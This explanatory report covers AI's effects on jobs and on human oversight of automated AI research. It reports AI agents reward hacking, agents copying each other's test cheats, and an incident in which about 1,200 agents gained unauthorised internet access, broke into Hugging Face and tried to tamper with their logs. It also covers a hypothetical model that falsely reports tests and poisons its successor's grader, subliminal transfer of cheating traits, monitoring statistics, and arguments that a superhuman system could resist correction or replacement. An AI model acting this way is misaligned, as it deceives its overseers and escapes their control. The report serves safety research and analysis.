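Managers may lose their jobs even if AI does none of the managing. If each manager supervises ten people and a department shrinks from 100 to 60, it needs six managers instead of ten. If AI also takes over scheduling and progress reports, so that each manager can supervise 15 people, the department needs four.

Large companies have been removing layers of management, though not always because of AI. In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told its divisions to raise the ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% within about six months. He cited bureaucracy and slow decisions. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic also hired managers for them, and would probably have cut both even without AI.

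The payroll data show little about managers because they classify people by age and occupation, not by rank. Employment is growing among exposed workers aged 35 to 49, which makes a general collapse of mid-career jobs unlikely, but the number of managers could still be falling while the number of senior specialists rises. The evidence that AI is displacing managers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it is displacing juniors. In the longer run, though, a company that hires few juniors today will have fewer people to promote.

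### Will AI developers lose their jobs first?

AI is likely to replace AI developers early. Their code is easy to test, their employers record most of what they do, and they are building the replacement themselves with little resistance.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research jobs will not be the first to disappear. A researcher's job includes long projects, coordination with colleagues, specialised software and often physical experiments, so a system that could do all of it could also do most other jobs. Epoch reviewed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, needed nothing but abstract reasoning. It then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern.

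The choice of medical scientists helps Epoch's case because they handle toxic materials and tissue samples, while most AI researchers work entirely at a computer, which agents can now operate. Using an AI model to label the tasks adds uncertainty. But Epoch's argument is about replacing researchers completely, so it can hold even though Claude already leads 26% of research work at Anthropic.

Epoch also argues that AI companies can earn far more by automating common office tasks than research, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. This explains what the companies will want to sell, but it is less convincing about what they will automate internally, because a company racing its rivals may value faster research at far more than the salaries it saves.

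Headcount at AI companies is hard to interpret. Meta's layoffs don't show that AI took over the work, because large technology companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to automation. A fast-growing developer could stop hiring juniors while its total headcount kept rising. National payroll studies don't report separately on these companies. The number of new posts at each level of seniority would be more informative than total headcount.

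AI developers are likely to be among the first to hand most of their tasks to AI, but not necessarily the first to lose their jobs. The tasks they still do limit the pace of research (Amdahl's law), so the people who do them become more valuable for a time. Call centre workers have no such protection, and their numbers are already falling.

The order in which jobs are automated also affects how much warning governments get. If Epoch is right, the public will see several waves of job losses before AI research can run without people. If AI research is automated first, ordinary labour statistics could look reassuring until very late.

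### Keeping the job and losing its meaning

Workers can also lose part of what they value in their work while keeping both the job and the salary. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, assumes that people value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that could do the same work leaves the worker's output as useful as before but reduces the difference the worker makes, even if nobody ever switches it on, because the customer would now get help even without the worker.

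This loss can lead to displacement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a support engineer would want $70,000 a year for a job that made no difference, but accepts $60,000 because being needed is worth $10,000. A developer then builds a system that costs $62,000 a year to run, too much to compete with the engineer at $60,000. But once the system exists, the engineer is no longer needed in the same way and wants $70,000 to stay. The developer can then sell the system for just under $70,000 and replace the engineer.

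The developer earns almost $8,000 a year. The employer pays almost $10,000 more than before, so together they are about $2,000 worse off, and the engineer is no better off in another job. Gans concludes that an invention can be profitable while making society poorer, because its price includes the value of the meaning it has destroyed. Developers may have an extra reason to automate meaningful, lower-paid work, because they can capture more of that value.

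If the engineer has a fixed contract, the salary doesn't adjust and the engineer bears the loss instead. The engineer would quit if the loss exceeded the worker rent. An AI company employee who keeps a high salary but feels that nothing they do matters is in roughly this position.

The model shows that such a loss is possible but doesn't show how large it would be. People may care more about colleagues, skill or status than about being indispensable, and many already do work that someone else could do equally well. The loss may matter most in research, medicine and teaching, where many people accept lower pay because they believe they are needed.

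### Does AI still need the workers it replaces?

Some people hope, with some reason, that displacement will limit itself, because AI learns from human work and companies lose that work when they replace their workers. An agent that had handled the support engineer's complaints from the start might have kept resetting passwords, and the next model would have learned to do the same from the agent's case notes. Ide cites a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI agents reduce the effort people put into learning, which shrinks the stock of public knowledge.

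But agents produce data too. An agent that handles a million complaints encounters far more reopened cases than any engineer, and can learn from them if the company records which repairs lasted. Models can also practise without a person to copy when the work is easy to check. They depend most on people where results take years to appear or success is a matter of judgement.

Even there, the dependence protects few jobs. A company that once employed a thousand experts may need only ten to correct its model. It also has little reason to train beginners if it can hire another company's experts later. If no company trains them, there will be a shortage when the current experts retire. By then, a worker displaced in 2026 would have been out of the profession for decades.

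## Can people supervise work they no longer do?

The ten experts a company keeps to correct its model may slowly lose the ability to do so because they no longer do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and handle the rest, which often includes the hardest cases, with little practice. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The first operators of an automated plant may still cope because they once ran it by hand, but later operators will not have that experience.

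An AI researcher who supervises agents is in a similar position. Suppose Claude reports that more worked examples greatly improved a small model's arithmetic, when the model had actually memorised the answers to some test questions that slipped into its training data. The researcher might miss this because they haven't built a dataset by hand for a year and have lost the skill. They might also have too much to read, if Claude ran forty experiments that day and they opened only three. Or Claude might have checked for duplicates with a statistical method they can't follow.

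Each failure needs a different remedy. Practice restores a reviewer's skill, but a reviewer with forty reports to read also needs time. Hiring more reviewers provides that time, but it only helps if some of them understand the method. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

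### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a development process needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a team's weekly code needs 20 hours of careful review and gets them, so the gap is zero. If AI multiplies the code by eight, as at Anthropic, and each line needs as much attention as before, the code needs 160 hours of review. Even if the team doubles its reviewing to 40 hours, the gap grows to 120 hours.

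Automation can also change how much oversight each piece of work needs. The work needs more if agents make more mistakes than people do, or if research moves so fast that each decision has larger consequences, and less if agents make fewer mistakes. A company's capacity for oversight depends on its staff's expertise, time and tools, but Chan and colleagues point out that a company may have the capacity and still skip the review to save money. They do not try to define how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how much speed to give up for it. The 20 hours in the example are therefore a matter of judgement.

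### Does using AI erode skill?

The best experiment so far tested how people learn a new skill with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. They randomly chose who could use AI while learning, then tested everyone without it. Developers who had used AI scored 17% lower and did not finish significantly faster, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). They did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which are skills a reviewer needs.

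The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the developers who worked without AI. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). But the experiment had only 52 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

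Developers who handed the task to the AI scored lowest. This fits Bainbridge's argument, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the developers chose how to use the AI. Those who cared least about learning the library may have been the most willing to delegate.

The experiment measured how well people learned something new, so its results apply more directly to the juniors who will replace today's experts than to the experts themselves. A researcher who has debugged training code for ten years may still remember how to do it after a year of delegating. Shen and Tamkin did not measure whether, or how quickly, people lose skills they already have.

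Some evidence suggests instead that people can build skills by working with AI. In the 2025 study of AI assistance in customer support, when an outage cut off the tool's suggestions, staff still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it. But the tool only suggested replies, and staff still handled every conversation themselves. Many developers in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) also felt that AI helped them expand their skills faster, though they worried about over-reliance and gaps in their knowledge. Some felt less confident about using a technology on their own after AI had helped them build it into a project. The developers' accounts are self-reports, and developers in METR's trial badly misjudged even their own speed.

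*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that neither experiments nor usage records can yet show whether AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but only show what they produced. An engineer who finishes twice as many tasks looks the same in those records whether or not they could do any of them alone. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that people who delegate a task while learning it tend to learn less.

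### Can people relearn the skill or do without it?

Lost skills matter less if reviewers no longer need them. Chan and colleagues compare AI oversight tools with higher-level programming languages. Programmers once wrote in assembly, a language close to the instructions a processor carries out. Most now write in higher-level languages, which a program called a compiler translates. They can build more complex software that still does roughly what they intended, and few ever need to read the compiler's output.

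The comparison works less well for agents. A compiler follows fixed rules, and its bugs are rare. An agent works from a request in ordinary language, which leaves a lot unsaid, and may fill the gaps differently each time. An agent asked to remove duplicate questions from the training data might delete the exact copies but keep a version that has "seven" instead of "7". A researcher who cannot read the code would have to find the mistake from its effects.

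Some expertise seems to be losing value. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On coding tasks, people from every major occupation could achieve their goals. But those who knew more about the subject of their work got more out of Claude per instruction, and people still made most of the decisions about what to do. A supervisor may therefore need to know the subject but not how to program fluently. The study does not show whether these people would have noticed a hidden fault, since a session could count as a success even if nobody found the fault.

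People can also relearn a skill if they have enough time and someone or something to learn from. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time for a team to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. That would be fast enough for planned work, but an engineer who has to decide tonight whether to stop a faulty training run cannot wait two months. The system will also keep changing while the team studies it. A company could prepare by having staff do some tasks by hand every month, but this would take up some of the time that automation was meant to save.

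### How little people still read

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam (2026), who works at OpenAI, warns that people are becoming both less able and less willing to take real responsibility for research that models carry out, and adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read another's output. Roon thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

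Anthropic seems to be moving in the same direction. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed the company on step 3, "pushing toward 4". On step 3, people manage by exception, getting involved only when something needs their attention. On step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands of them run while people steer. Anthropic quotes an employee who wrote about the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

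These are the impressions of a few people, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for August 2026. The company's monitoring covered over a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. About 50 priority cases a week reached people.

If the billion decisions all fell within that month, the monitoring blocked about 21,000 of them, and people saw about 220 priority cases, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. Even if every case began with a blocked decision, people looked closely at only about one block in a hundred.

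These shares show that the company depends almost entirely on automated checks to decide what people see, but they do not prove that oversight was poor. Many of an agent's decisions are as minor as opening a file, and nobody would want a person to check each one. Staff may also look at agents' work in ways the figures leave out, such as reading a final report.

The block rate is also a poor measure of how many harmful decisions got through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the billion decisions were harmful and the monitoring blocked 900 of them. The other 20,000 or so blocks would be false alarms, and 100 harmful decisions would have got through. Now suppose 10,000 were harmful and the monitoring still blocked only 900. Anthropic would report the same block rate, but 9,100 harmful decisions would have got through.

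Reading a random sample would hardly help to tell these cases apart. In the first case, only one in ten million of the allowed decisions was harmful, so people would have to read about 30 million of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Chan and colleagues suggest a more practical test called oversight red-teaming, in which the company tells an AI system to sabotage some experiments and counts how many attempts its normal oversight detects. If 90 of 100 attempts are detected, the company can estimate that its detection rate is about 90%, at least for the kinds of sabotage it thought to test.

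Monitoring also leaves records that people can search later. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. One of the incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, although the evidence had been in its files for those seven months. These were tests of models rather than the everyday work in the monitoring figures.

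### Code review in open-source projects

AI companies do not publish how well their staff understand the code that agents write, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at open-source projects, where anyone can see the reviews. They collected data from 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. To change such a project, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on before it becomes part of the code. They compared pull requests from early 2024, before programming agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026.

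Over that time, the median regular contributor's submissions rose from about 6,300 lines of code a quarter to about 17,700. By spring 2026, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. The true share was probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without detected AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use. However, this difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors rather than pull requests, so a few very busy projects may account for it.

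In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, they wrote about 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Much of this decline may be due to the volume of code rather than carelessness. If code per contributor nearly tripled while comments per line fell by slightly more than half, reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before, but across much more code.

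Changes from accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter received the least human review. The study calls these accounts fleet operators because they use automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by spring 2026, or about 40% among projects active throughout the study. These accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15% over the same period. The study identified them by volume alone, so some of their changes may be routine updates that never needed careful review.

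Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, or may let an automated checker handle small corrections. The line counts also include files that programs generate and nobody normally reads, which lowers the comment rate. Open-source volunteers may behave differently from paid staff at AI companies. The study is good evidence that review did not keep up with the growth in code, but it cannot show how many faults got through as a result.

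### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, an oral examination that tests people's understanding directly and has consequences for the company. The idea builds on Lin and colleagues (2026), who argue that oversight becomes an empty formality when human understanding falls below a minimum level. Lin and colleagues would check regularly, without AI assistance, whether people are above that level.

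Outside auditors first learn how the company builds its models, much as a new employee would. They then follow its projects and choose contributions to examine, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team suddenly merging three times as much code. The auditors study the code and records before telling the team, then meet with the team soon afterwards so that it has little time to cram.

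The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Together, they have to explain in depth how the contribution works, why they designed it that way and how they made their decisions. They also need to know the results well, but do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully do. Each important aspect needs only one person who understands it, but that person should have understood it when the team approved the work.

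An invented example in the paper shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built a system that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditor that the system ignores any test that stops early. The auditor asks to see where this happens, and a colleague finds that the system instead gives such a test the median score for each missing result. An unfinished version could therefore beat a finished one on tests it never took. Nobody in the room knows whether this has already happened, and the team fails the audit.

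In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange result, repeats the test and discards the first run, but cannot properly justify discarding it. The audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether their scientific judgement is good. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the engineer knows what happened and understands the weakness once the auditor points it out.

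A team with a minor gap passes on the condition that it fixes the gap by a deadline. If a team fails, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on the contribution until the team can demonstrate understanding. After repeated failures, a whole department can lose its right to release anything and be forced to undo earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board. The company may not punish individuals for a bad result, since that would encourage them to hide what they do not know.

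### How many audits are enough?

A company cannot examine everything, so the auditors rely on sampling. If a team would fail an audit on a share f of its contributions, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

At a failure rate of 25%, each audit has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 17 audits in a row find nothing is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, so the auditors find at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

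| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance that 17 audits find a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 58% |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 | 16% |

Seventeen audits a quarter would therefore reveal whether many of a company's teams had stopped understanding their own work, but could easily miss a rare gap in a crucial system. If all 17 teams pass, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%. This is why Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to look for warning signs. These figures hold only if auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the chance of catching a 25% failure rate with 17 audits falls from 99% to about 90%.

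### Cost and cheating

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of company staff time. This excludes the time needed to train the auditors and give them access to internal systems. Each audit would take about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours, which is very little for a large AI company.

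The audits would slow engineers down mainly by requiring someone to understand every important part of the code. If engineers merge more code because they no longer read all of it, they would lose some of that speed. Whether this is worth it depends on how many serious faults the extra reading would prevent, which nobody has measured. A company would also find it much harder to pause a release worth billions of dollars than to attend a 90-minute meeting, so it would have more reason to weaken the penalties than any other part of the scheme.

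Teams could cheat by having an agent write a study guide to the code it wrote, then memorising it the night before the audit. The short notice and the follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors would also look for design notes from the time of the decision, but an agent can write convincing design notes too. Cramming would still teach the team how its system works, though the team should have known this before approving it.

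Auditors might also be lenient with a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. No company has tried comprehension audits yet, and even a pilot might be hard to interpret. If it found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the auditors might have asked the wrong questions.

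### Should AI do the reviewing instead?

An AI reviewer can read every line, does not get bored after half an hour, and costs far less than an engineer. Human reviewers are therefore most useful on the code where the AI misses the most faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 serious faults enter a company's code in a year and an AI reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving 200. Suppose also that people catch 60% of the faults in whatever they read. If they have time for only 1% of the code and choose it at random, they will find about one of the remaining 200. If the AI could direct them to a small part of the code that contains half of those faults, they would find about 60.

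The AI may fail to detect its own weaknesses. If one copy of a model fails to treat "seven" and "7" as the same number, another copy reviewing its work may make the same mistake and report no problem. A model from another developer might catch the error, though models trained on similar data can share some of the same blind spots. An AI reviewer also has to catch deliberate misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

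Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. But nobody has proved that human review is adequate either, and a tired engineer may catch fewer faults than a model. A fairer test would give people, AI reviewers and combinations of the two the same work with planted faults, and count how many each finds. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar exercise with real faults, in which a company traces each fault back and checks how much human and automated review it had received.

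Even if AI reviewers did better in such a comparison, the company would still need some people who understand the work. Someone has to choose which faults to plant, recognise a new kind of fault that no reviewer was looking for, and decide whether a warning is serious enough to stop a project. They also have to understand the monitoring software, which agents may have written.

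## How could people lose control of successor systems?

When an AI model helps write the code, training data and tests for the next model, its flaws can pass to that model, which may then help build and check a third. People could lose control if flaws build up faster than anyone finds them, until the flawed systems are too capable to correct or replace. Nobody has seen this whole process happen, but researchers have tested several of the steps, and some have shown that AI can also repair a successor's flaws.

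### From one model to the next

Suppose a company uses model A to help build its successor, B. Model A has a small flaw. It sometimes reports that a program passed its tests when A never ran them. The company asks A to write 100,000 practice programming tasks for B, along with software to grade B's attempts. A's software gives B points for reporting that the tests passed, without checking the log to confirm that they ran.

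B trains on these tasks and learns that a report earns points whether or not it is true. Before release, engineers read 50 of B's reports. If 2% of B's reports are false, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains no false reports. Even if it does contain one, the engineers will notice only if they look at the log.

B then helps build C by writing new practice tasks and the honesty test that C must pass. It reuses A's marking software because nobody has ever complained about it. C gets a perfect score, so the company lets it write the daily summary that managers read before deciding whether to continue a training run. The managers can still stop the run, but they no longer know when they should, because they rely on C's summary to decide.

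This would be a passive loss of control, whereas an active one requires a system that resists correction. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes the end point as an unrecoverable alignment failure, meaning misalignment that people can no longer fix. Today, a company with a misaligned model can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system might defeat all of these remedies by misrepresenting its intentions, resisting correction and preventing its own replacement. The managers in the example could still go back to an earlier model, but that would help only if they knew that the flaw began with A.

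### Error, reward hacking and deliberate interference

Model A may have produced the faulty marking software by mistake, for example by misunderstanding what the log contained. It may have been reward hacking, if the company scored A by how many of B's attempts passed and lax marking was the easiest way to raise that number. Or it may have interfered deliberately, to preserve its own habits in B or give B an aim the company had not chosen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

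Each cause calls for a different check. Honest errors aren't deliberately hidden, so ordinary review has a fair chance of finding them. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the automated review would have caught some errors that human review did not.

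Reward hacking exploits weaknesses in a particular test, so a second test that the system has never trained on may expose it. Deliberate interference would be harder to find, because a capable system could choose faults that its checkers are likely to miss. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that recent models have become harder to oversee, and Lermen says that recent models can often detect when someone is testing them.

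Researchers have observed honest errors and reward hacking many times. Deliberate interference with a successor is mostly a prediction about more capable systems.

### A toy model of inherited flaws

A simple calculation shows why the quality of the checks matters so much. In this toy model, each generation adds n new flaws, and checks remove a share c of the flaws it inherits. If one generation has F flaws, the next has

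(1 − c) × F + n.

If each generation adds n flaws and checks remove a fraction c of the existing flaws, the number of flaws, F, stops changing when F = n/c, because the checks then remove as many flaws as the generation adds. When n is 1, F settles at 2 if c is 0.5 and at 10 if c is 0.1.

Both results assume that the checks stay equally good, but in the example, B wrote the honesty test for C. Suppose each model checks its successor, and every flaw makes it a worse checker, so that c = 0.5/(1 + F). A flawless checker then removes half the inherited flaws, and a checker with one flaw removes a quarter. The checks remove 0.5 × F/(1 + F) flaws per generation, which is always less than half a flaw. Since each generation adds one flaw, the number of flaws keeps growing.

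| Generation | Checks remove half (c = 0.5) | Checks remove a tenth (c = 0.1) | Flawed models do the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| In the long run | 2 | 10 | no limit |

After ten generations, the last two columns are almost the same. A company that only counted its models' flaws could not tell whether the number would level off or keep rising. It would also have to know how well the checks worked and whether they were getting worse. The company could keep the checks from getting worse by using checkers that do not descend from the model, such as people, another developer's model, or old tests that no model has helped to write.

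All the numbers here are invented, and real flaws vary in severity. One model that conceals failed safety tests may be more dangerous than ten that misspell file names. Risk can also grow while the number of flaws stays steady, because the same flaw can do more damage in a more capable model. But better models may introduce fewer new flaws. If the number of new flaws, n, falls by half, the level at which the total settles also falls by half.

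### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The company could try to protect B by reading the training data and deleting anything suspicious, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiments. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete every reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a student model on the rest. Although this training data never mentions cats, the student may become much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

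*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that its size depends on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that a tendency to cheat can pass to a student in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. They altered a teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess program it could not beat fairly. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Students trained on numbers from non-cheating teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number sequences alone did not cause the increase.

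In another experiment, the teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with a man's name. People testing a model can easily miss a behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

These students had more to learn from than the numbers themselves. In the chess experiment, they trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next symbols, which carry more information than finished text. They also shared the teacher's base model.

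Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In their experiments, it appeared with LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small add-on to the model, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect does not require LoRA, or a teacher and student with the same architecture or initial weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo models trained on each other's numbers.

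The effect is therefore real, but nobody yet knows how often it would occur when developing a frontier model. A company that trains several versions of one base model comes fairly close to the experimental conditions. The risk may be smaller for a successor that starts from fresh weights and learns mostly from other sources.

A model can also pass on a trait by scoring another model's outputs. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge model with a particular trait to score a student model's outputs, and the student acquired the trait from the scores alone. In the example, B could therefore influence C even if people wrote all of C's practice tasks and B only scored the answers.

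### How cheating spreads among agents

Flaws can also spread between agents of the same generation that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code around particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code around the faulty test to pass it.

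When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating can spread among AI agents even when a reviewer rejects it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw it cheated as well. The record gave them a working method, even when the method was labeled as forbidden. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

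Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. In networks of 256 agents, 30% were cheating by the fourth round when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. So in the example of A, B and C, an engineer who found the false reports would do well to speak up before the company accepted B's work as a model for later agents.

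These agents' weights never changed, so the experiments show how cheating spreads through shared records, not how a successor inherits it. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes. Cheating could still reach a successor if a company collected accepted work and trained the next model on it. Vaid acknowledges that whether this would cause lasting misalignment is an open question.

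The rate of copying also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages do not measure how common cheating is in ordinary work.

In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents influenced each other outside an experiment on cheating. About 1,200 agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they communicated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their activity, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues.

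METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack by agents that lasted several days. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. The agents also attempted tampering, which shows that agents may interfere with the records people need for oversight. They were not building a successor, so the incident is evidence about containment, not inherited flaws.

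### Can AI repair its successors?

Flaws might not build up steadily, because models can help remove them. Automated researchers can try far more repairs than people can, and some of their results have been impressive.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model had to teach a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong model recovered:

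(strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result).

For example, if the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model could reach 80% after training on correct answers, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. In the example with 60% and 80%, the researchers' result would correspond to about 65% correct answers and the agents' result to about 79%. The agents designed the experiments themselves, and the work cost about $18,000.

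The comparison favoured the agents in some ways. They worked for many more hours and could submit unlimited answers for scoring, which makes it easier to fit a method to one test. Their best method still recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, two tasks it had not been designed for. Another successful method worked on mathematics but made programming results worse.

The best-known weakness of the result is that it did not carry over to a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their trial was at fault because it used only one simple way of obtaining the model's judgements. But they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop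 them.

Some agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt more directly with misalignment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with four other agents.

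The top methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

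Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve the alignment of a more capable one, which is the case that matters most for successors. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. A model can therefore repair at least some flaws in a stronger one, which would raise c in the toy model.

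The result covers only flaws that people had already identified and learned to measure. The false reports in the example would be a good target for the agents, but only after someone had written a test that checks the log. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Automated researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. The agents and the monitor that confirmed the cases were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the true number could be higher if they shared a blind spot.

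### Does safety research keep pace?

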